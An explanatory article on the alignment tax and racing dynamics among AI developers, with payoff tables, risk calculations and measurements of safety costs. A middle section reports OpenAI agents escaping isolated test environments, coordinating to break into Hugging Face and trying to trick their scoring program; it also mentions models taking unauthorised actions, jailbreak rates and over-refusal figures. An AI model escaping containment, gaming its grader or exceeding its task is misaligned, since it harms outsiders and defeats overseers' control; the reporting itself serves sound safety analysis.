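# Racing dynamics and the alignment tax: why one safe AI developer does not remove the risk from the others

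## What are the alignment tax and an AI race?

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in money, time or performance, to build an AI system that reliably does what its developers and users intend. An AI race is a competition in which developers gain by building a system before their rivals do. The first idea comes from AI safety research and the second from economics. AI governance researchers often discuss them together because how much a developer loses by taking care depends on its competition. A developer with no rivals can spend six extra months on safety and lose little besides time, but one with a close rival may also lose customers, investors or, if it is a state, a military advantage.

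### What alignment means

Alignment is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, need it because companies first train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this goal is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. After this first stage, a model may make up facts, produce abusive text or ignore the question, so developers train it further.

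In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano gave a narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples, thinking the employer likes them, is still aligned even if the employer actually prefers oranges. Christiano also called the definition extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a piece of software.

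Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a definition of alignment they could test, so they called a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that these aims can conflict, for instance when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

What counts as part of the alignment tax depends on how alignment is defined. Christiano separates alignment from competence, so one can ask how much competence a developer gives up by insisting on alignment. If alignment includes helpfulness, some effects of alignment training are plainly improvements, and the "tax" may be negative.

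### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it requires extra code and testing, and because the team cannot always do things the fastest way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing power, one careful and one cutting every possible corner, and argued that the careful one would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. The argument rested largely on analogy with other engineering. For example, the software for some space missions cost NASA about a hundred times as much per line as ordinary code because it had to be almost free of bugs.

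Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk Christiano gave at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2019, and notes that he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. The written version is *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is as competent as possible. The tax is the gap between the two, or in his words, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

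### The narrow sense and the broad sense

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "alignment tax" narrowly, for the performance a model loses when its developer aligns it. They measure it by comparing the model's scores on the same test with and without the alignment step. Askell and colleagues did this with one of the gentlest alignment methods. Before each task, they gave the model fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On programming problems, their small models did worse with these conversations, while their two largest did better, so the paper has a heading on alignment "taxes/bonuses". Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance.

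Ouyang and colleagues used a stronger method. People ranked the model's answers, and the researchers then trained the model to give answers like the ones ranked high. The resulting models followed instructions much better than the original, GPT-3, but at first scored lower on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. This drop in scores is the alignment tax in its narrow sense.

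In the broad sense, the tax is everything a developer spends or gives up to make a system aligned rather than unaligned. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines it this way and gives "safety tax" as a synonym. Besides lost performance, the tax includes safety staff, the computing power used for tests and monitoring, and the weeks a finished model waits for its evaluations. A developer may also turn away customers it does not trust, or pass up a profitable use because it cannot yet make the system safe there. Benchmarks don't measure these other losses, so an aligned model can match an unaligned one on every benchmark and still have reached the market four months later.

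Strictly speaking, turning away a dangerous customer has little to do with alignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where people deliberately do harm with an AI, from misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not want. If alignment means doing what the user wants, a perfectly aligned model could still help a criminal. But both kinds of protection draw on the same budget and schedule, and a rival can skip both, so it makes sense to count them together when considering the economics of a race.

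The size of the alignment tax is an open empirical question. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* describes two extremes. Under "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. According to the entry, the actual tax probably lies somewhere in between.

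### Reducing the tax or paying it

Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, and much of the later debate fits under one or the other.

One way to deal with the alignment tax is to reduce it through technical research. Researchers can make methods that are already easy to align more competitive, or find ways to align the methods that already perform best. Ouyang and colleagues offer a small example of the second approach. When their training lowered the model's test scores, they mixed some of the original next-word training back in. This recovered most of the lost performance, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and some of the reading tests. They wanted a low tax because people might not adopt a technique with a high one, and would then have an incentive to use more capable, unaligned models.

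The other way is to get developers to accept whatever tax is left. That can mean persuading a single company, or helping a group of companies or governments coordinate so that all of them accept it.

The word "tax" is misleading because no authority imposes the alignment tax. An ordinary tax falls on every firm in a market and leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged, but a developer bears the alignment tax alone unless its rivals choose to bear it too.

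### What makes a competition a race

A race differs from most market competition because the order of arrival matters, so each developer gains by moving faster than the others. Economists have studied patent races, in which only the first inventor gets protection, since at least the 1970s. The prize in AI is less clear-cut. It may be revenue, control over how the world uses the technology or, for a state, strategic advantage.

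Some definitions of an AI race include a claim about its effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on the judgements of 272 experts, describes competitive dynamics as developers or states rushing to build and apply AI for economic or strategic gain, which increases the risk that they release unsafe systems. Evidence could in principle count against the claim that racing increases this risk, so it is better to keep that claim out of the definition. Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", which makes other dangers more likely and more severe but is not a separate danger.

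A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026, the strongest publicly released models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The gaps at the top are small. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are Chinese and some months behind.

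### Why both developers cut safety

An externality is a cost that an action imposes on people other than the one who takes it. A factory that dumps its waste into a river saves money on disposal, but the pollution harms the towns downstream. A developer's decision to skip safety work also has an externality if the unsafe AI system can injure people who never dealt with the developer.

An invented example shows how this affects a race. Suppose, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 points. Each can be careful and accept the alignment tax, or be fast and skip it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 points on average. If only one is fast, it has a 90% chance of winning, worth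 90 points on average, and the careful developer's chance is worth 10. Each developer that goes fast also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers the average result for both A and B by 20 points.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −10, B gets 70 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 70, B gets −10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 50 points by being careful and 70 by being fast. If B is fast, A loses 10 points by being careful and gains 10 by being fast. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. They end up with 10 points each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful.

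Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If only A switched to being careful, A would fall from 10 points to −10. Both players would do better if both were careful, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 20 points by going fast instead. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players can go fast even if they know all the payoffs and fear the disaster.

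When A switches from careful to fast while B stays careful, B loses 60 points. Of these, 40 are the share of the prize that B loses to A, and 20 come from B's exposure to the danger A has created. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a related separation in a much more detailed model, between a "hazard externality", a part that comes from the contest itself, and a part that comes from discounting, which means valuing later rewards less than earlier ones.

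The table does not include effects on the rest of the world. Suppose each fast developer also imposes an average loss of 500 points on everyone else. The numbers in the table would stay the same, so the developers would make the same choices.

The result depends on the numbers. A developer that goes fast gains 40 points of prize and loses 20 points through added danger to itself. If that loss were more than 40 points, both developers would be careful without any agreement. They would also be careful if research reduced the tax enough. For example, if a careful developer won 45 times in 100 against a fast one, instead of 10, speed would gain only 5 points, less than the 20 lost to danger. Alternatively, with the tax unchanged, a 25-point fine for going fast would make being careful the better choice against either kind of rival, and both would pay the tax. These last two changes correspond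 to Christiano's two responses.

The table describes one possible race and does not prove that AI developers are in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition becomes this kind of collective-action problem under some conditions, and that legal liability, coordination or the commercial value of a reliable product can change the outcome.

Real developers also choose more than once, and they watch each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race over at least five rounds. A "Safe" move took a player one step forward. An "Unsafe" move took the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or drew. Unlike the hazard in the table, this risk was not shared with the other player. Players still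 chose Unsafe often, even where the risk could climb to 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and they tended to choose it when they were behind. The researchers had not planned those last two comparisons in advance. Their main planned comparison, between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference in how often people played Unsafe.

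## Why does one safe developer not remove the danger?

Suppose one AI developer solves its own safety problem completely, so that every system it builds does what it should and harms nobody. The danger from AI would shrink but not disappear, because other developers build AI systems too. The argument has four premises:

1. Several developers can build AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe, or soon will be able to.
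2. If any one of those systems caused a catastrophe, it would also harm people who had nothing to do with its developer.
3. A developer's safeguards work only on its own systems.
4. At least one of the other developers will not adopt safeguards that are as good.

If all four are true, some danger remains however careful the one developer is. This doesn't establish how much danger remains or imply that the careful developer is wasting its effort.

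### How far behind the other developers are

Other developers are only months behind the three leading American companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026.

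General scores are only a rough guide to danger, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind on cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the closed models. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for a newer open-weight model.

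These figures depend heavily on the test. On short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with a closed model released five months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different benchmarks and put the same model about eight months behind.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because the leading models sometimes improve in jumps. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, then the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only a handful of closed models had done before. The simulated network had no active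 defenders, so the test was easier than attacking a well-protected company.

All of these estimates compare models that the public can use or soon will. The lag behind the real frontier is longer, because the leading companies also have unreleased models. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that only one developer will be able to build dangerous systems for long. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

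### Whether the harm reaches outsiders

Many AI failures hurt only the people who use the system. If one company's hiring software discriminates against some applicants, an employer can avoid the problem by buying from a more careful company. The argument is about harm that spreads, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, where choosing a careful supplier gives no protection.

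In July 2026, one developer's systems harmed a company that had no part in building or testing them. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, with reduced safeguards, in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

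The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to work together and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

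Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Some joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

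Anthropic and Google could not have prevented this by making their own models safe. Safeguards that a developer adds only when it releases a product would not have prevented it either, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The incident is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because it was an intrusion into one company, while Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He still worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. The July events don't confirm that forecast, but they do show that harm can reach an outsider without anyone having intended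 it.

METR's evidence has limits too. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, and that period excluded earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

### What one developer's safeguards cover

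A developer can train, test and monitor its own models and refuse to serve customers it distrusts, but it has no such control over a rival's models. It also loses control of its own models if it publishes their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and, as AISI points out, the release is irreversible.

Careful developers can still do some good beyond their own products by publishing alignment methods or offering tools that find security flaws before attackers do. But a published method protects people from a rival's model only if the rival uses it, and a security tool helps only those who install it and fix the flaws it finds.

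### Why other developers may not match it

A developer may skip a safeguard because it costs too much. This cost is called the alignment tax, and a race makes the problem worse. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

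Another developer may be willing to accept the alignment tax but not have the safety method. The inventor may have kept it secret, or it may not work on a different kind of model. It may also require people and equipment that a smaller developer lacks. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. A laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power could be unable to copy this even after reading about it.

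Finally, a developer may have the method and the means to use it, but not want to. Some developers think the danger is exaggerated. Others may want to do harm, and alignment does not help against them, since an AI system can be aligned with a malicious owner. Martin cites an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use its Claude models for research that could help build biological weapons. Those users were Anthropic's customers, so it could at least detect them and write about them. A state or criminal group with its own model would face no such supervision.

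The alignment tax is only the first of these obstacles. If it were zero, a developer that knows the method and wants an aligned system would have no reason to deploy an unaligned one. But a zero tax wouldn't help a developer that lacks the method or change the aims of a malicious one.

Some evidence suggests that developers' precautions differ. Grey and Segerie reproduce an index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that graded seven companies on existential safety in the summer of 2025. Anthropic came first with a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored zero. The grades are more than a year old and reflect one organisation's criteria. If they are even roughly right, the perfectly safe developer imagined here did not exist in 2025. More recently, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations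 in their tests.

### How much danger one safe developer removes

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much difference one safe developer could make. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period.

Each developer has a 95% chance of causing no catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or about 77.4%, which leaves a 22.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. In general, if the developers' individual risks are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the total risk is

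1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If one of the five developers becomes perfectly safe, the other four still pose a 5% risk each, and the total falls to 18.5%. If all five instead halve their risk to 2.5%, the total falls to 11.9%. Making two developers perfectly safe would still leave 14.3%, so halving every developer's risk lowers the total more than eliminating the risk from two of them.

With the same numbers, eliminating the alignment tax would remove only part of the risk. Suppose one developer is already safe and, of the other four, two skip the alignment method because of its tax, one doesn't have the method and one doesn't want it. Cutting the tax to zero would lead the first two to adopt the method, which would nearly halve the total risk, from 18.5% to 9.8%. The remaining 9.8% comes from the other two developers, whose reasons for not using the method are unrelated to the tax.

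The results change if failures are correlated or if one developer is much riskier than the others.

| Starting point | Total risk | One developer becomes perfectly safe | Every developer halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent risks of 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% | 11.9% |
| Five risks of 5% that always occur together | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| One risk of 20% and four of 1%, all independent | 23.2% | 3.9% if it is the riskiest, 22.4% if it is one of the others | 11.8% |

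Failures could occur together if all the developers train their models in similar ways and introduce the same flaw. The total risk is then lower than if the failures were independent, but one developer would not reduce it by fixing only its own models, because the other four would still fail in the same circumstances. Publishing the fix could remove the entire risk if the others used it. Real failures are probably partly correlated. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI blamed its own incident partly on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way, and noted that this also occurs in current frontier models generally.

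If one developer carries most of the risk, the benefit of making a developer safe depends on which one it is. In the table, making the riskiest developer perfectly safe removes more than four fifths of the danger, while doing the same for any other removes less than one percentage point. A developer that volunteers for strict safeguards was probably fairly careful already, so voluntary action may well leave most of the risk in place.

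A single developer's effort still matters, because reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 22.6% to 18.5% would be a large benefit. The calculation assumes that the other developers carry on as before, but in a real race they might respond by taking more care or less.

### Weakest links and best shots

Safety from catastrophe is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they can enjoy what others provide. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the size of this shortfall depends on how individual contributions combine.

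The traditional assumption was that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer described two other types of good. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. With a best-shot good, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides, so a single success is enough.

AI safety has elements of both. Discovering an alignment method is close to a best-shot good, since one laboratory can find it and publish it for everyone. Using the method is closer to a weakest-link good, because one developer that doesn't use it can put everyone in danger. The weakest-link description fits best when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest. When the five developers have equal and independent risks, each adds to the total, so their efforts combine more like a sum.

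Hirshleifer found that underprovision tends to be considerably milder for weakest-link goods, and worse for best-shot goods, than for goods whose level is the sum of all contributions. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, so a person who gives less also receives less and cannot free-ride on the others. With a best-shot good, one success is enough, so each person is tempted to wait for someone else to achieve it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

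This result, which suggests that developers would look after a weakest-link good fairly well, probably does not carry over to a race. In an ordinary public-goods problem, someone who contributes less gains only what they hold back. A developer that skips safety may also take the prize from its rival, as in the earlier two-developer example. The result also relies on every participant valuing the good. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger, or wants to cause it, has no reason to take precautions. If the others expect it to fail, they have less reason to take precautions themselves.

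### When well-meaning developers disagree

Even if every developer wants to avoid a catastrophe, one may cause it by misjudging the risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

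The developer with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include one whose estimate is far too optimistic. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases such a model. If one developer's judgement becomes perfect, the chance falls only to 34%.

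Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, and sometimes hold back even when their own estimate favours acting. For AI developers, that would mean comparing evidence before a release they cannot undo. The unilateralist's curse is weaker if developers' errors are correlated, for instance if they all rely on the same safety tests. This lowers the chance that any of them releases a harmful model, but if one is wrong, the others probably are too.

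### When the argument fails

The argument fails if only one developer can build dangerous systems, because then only that developer's systems need to be safe. With a lag of three to eight months, this situation is unlikely to last unless progress becomes so fast that a few months' lead means a very large difference in ability. A careful leader might then be able to protect everyone else, but it would have to do more than make its own systems safe.

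The argument also fails if defenders can contain the harm from an unsafe system. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in its defence. If defences like this keep up with attacks, one careless developer cannot endanger everyone. Such defences are more promising against computer attacks than against an engineered disease, which can spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine.

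The argument also fails if all the other developers match the safe one. Even if a safety method has a low alignment tax, they will do this only if they have access to the method and either want to use it or have to, for example because the law requires it and someone checks that they comply.

Finally, the argument matters much less in practice if the developer that becomes safe posed most of the danger. In the example where one developer poses a 20% risk and four others pose 1% each, making the riskiest developer safe leaves a total risk of 3.9%, even though the other four have changed nothing.

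## How large is the alignment tax, and who pays it?

The parts of the alignment tax are measured in different units, so no single figure captures it. In the best recent results, alignment training lowers a language model's scores on general tests by about one point, and a filter against dangerous requests adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. Delays and lost business are probably the larger burdens today. Developers have held back models or paused training for a few weeks to about six months.

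### Lost performance

In early measurements, Askell and colleagues (2021) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found modest losses, which either disappeared in larger models or could mostly be recovered. Later researchers tried merging models to reduce the loss, and this worked best of the methods Lin and colleagues compared. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a slight loss remained.

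Much larger losses appeared in early 2025 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average score on two mathematics tests and one science test fell from 63.4 to 32.5. The model had scored 40.8 before its reasoning training, so ten minutes of safety training on eight chips erased more than the model had gained from learning to reason.

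Training on SafeChain, a dataset of refusals with longer written reasoning, lowered the average score less, to 56.3, but it also gave less protection, and the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions. With another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the science score by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable if developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

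Researchers have since tried to avoid that sequence. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained for both goals at once. At each step, they calculated the change to the model's parameters that would improve safety, *s*, and the change that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflicted, meaning that their dot product *s·r* was negative, they replaced *s* with

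*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

This removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest. For very small training steps, what remains cannot reduce reasoning performance. Real steps are larger, so some loss is still possible.

| Model | Alignment method | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
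| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1, an earlier method | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | STAR-1 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The s1.1-32B scores come from different tests than the others, so only the changes are comparable. On the 7B model, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, with a loss of 0.7 points. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

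However, the 7B model's score on one of the two programming tests fell by six points, a loss the average obscures because most of its other scores rose slightly. The model also became too cautious. It originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests worded to look dangerous. After SAVeR², it refused 22.3% even with extra training against this problem, and 47.7% without it. Sun and colleagues describe their method as effectively eliminating the safety tax, which is roughly right for reasoning but not for wrongly refused requests.

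Some scores improve with alignment. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested another method on four models with two to eight billion parameters. Most scores changed by less than four points, but all four models gained 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the trade-off depends on how researchers train and test the model, and that they should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

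Nearly all of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on the leading closed models, because they would need a version of each model from before its alignment training.

### The cost of running a filter

Some safeguards cost money every time someone uses the model. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because they guard against misuse, their cost counts as part of the alignment tax only in the broad sense of the term.

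The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, though Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant.

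A year later, the filter needed far less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A very simple classifier called a probe checks every conversation by reading the model's internal activations. The model produces these anyway, so the check adds almost no compute. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a second classifier, a small language model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total overhead at roughly 1%. The new system was also harder to beat, and about 198,000 attempts turned up only one serious vulnerability.

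The system refused 0.05% of requests during a month of tests on real traffic. Anthropic compares this with the earlier 0.38%, but the new design may account for little of the drop, because the older kind of filter refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems side by side.

The 1% overhead doesn't include the work of building the filter. The paper has 29 authors, and people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system. This work is about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's resources. A safeguard can also be hard to add to an existing training process. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts this difficulty as part of the tax, and recommends its own method partly because developers only need to add synthetic text to their usual training data.

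### What users lose

Users bear part of the alignment tax when a model refuses a harmless request or gives a less useful answer. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared this loss across languages. They removed the tendency to refuse from copies of four open models, then gave the originals and the copies harmless questions that sounded risky, in English and five other languages. They measured the loss by how often another AI model judged the modified copy's answer more helpful than the original's.

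This loss of usefulness was generally larger for people writing in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai than for people writing in English. Many of these users also got less protection from harmful answers. Those writing in Chinese got nearly as much protection as those writing in English but still lost more usefulness in most of the models. Refusals explained only part of the difference. Even when both versions of a model answered, the version with safeguards tended to give less practical detail and cover less of the topic.

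Counting refusals therefore understates what users lose. But these questions were chosen to trigger safeguards, so the results don't show how much users lose in everyday use.

### Delays

Developers have also delayed models for safety reasons. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. He thought the delay, one of the longest on record, had "real commercial consequences", though nobody can know how well Claude would have done if it had come out first.

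In 2026, delays became more common:

- Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Amodei's account in Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.
- After its models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by September.
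- OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, and a week later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported. The model had been due in October.
- Anthropic moved the start of its next big training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and reassigned more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

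These delays hurt a developer in different ways. A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales and customer feedback, but its own researchers can often keep using the model. A pause in training also delays the next model, as does a limit on internal use, since developers increasingly rely on their models for research. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

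Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it has a reason to emphasise its sacrifices. Some of the delays might have happened anyway, for example because a model wasn't ready or the company was short of computing power.

### Turning a percentage into months

One can compare the extra computing power a filter uses with a delay by converting both into lead time, the number of months a developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose a developer uses half of its computing power to train new models and half to serve customers. It then adds a filter that increases the computing power needed to serve customers by 23.7%, as Anthropic's first version did. If the developer can't get more chips and takes all the extra computing power from training, it has 76.3% as much left for training as before.

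Suppose also that a rival is identical except that it has no filter, that both developers' computing power grows fourfold every year, and that a model's capability depends only on the computing power used to train it. The careful developer reaches its rival's current level after *t* months, where

0.763 × 4^(*t*/12) = 1.

Solving for *t* gives 12 × ln(1/0.763) / ln 4, or about 2.3 months. For a filter that adds 1%, the result is less than three days.

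The fourfold growth rate is an assumption. Faster growth would shorten the delay, because the careful developer would make up the missing computing power sooner.

| Extra cost of serving customers | Delay if computing power doubles each year | Delay if it grows fourfold | Delay if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 23.7% | 4.7 months | 2.3 months | 1.4 months |
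| 50% | 12 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |

A loss of 2.3 months would use up most of the leading companies' three-month lead over the best open-weight models on general tests, while a loss of three days would hardly matter. Starting a training run six weeks late sets a developer back by up to 1.4 months whatever the growth rate, many times more than the newer filter does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". With the top developers nearly tied, such a delay could decide which of them leads.

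The calculation probably overstates how much a filter delays a developer. A real developer could rent more chips or raise its prices, and so spend money on the filter instead of losing time. But the calculation also leaves out the engineers who build the filter and could otherwise have worked on the next model.

### Lost business

A developer also loses revenue when it restricts who can use a model. While Anthropic held back Mythos, most potential customers could not buy access to it. Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin. There are no public figures for the sales lost to either restriction, and some customers may have bought a weaker Claude model instead.

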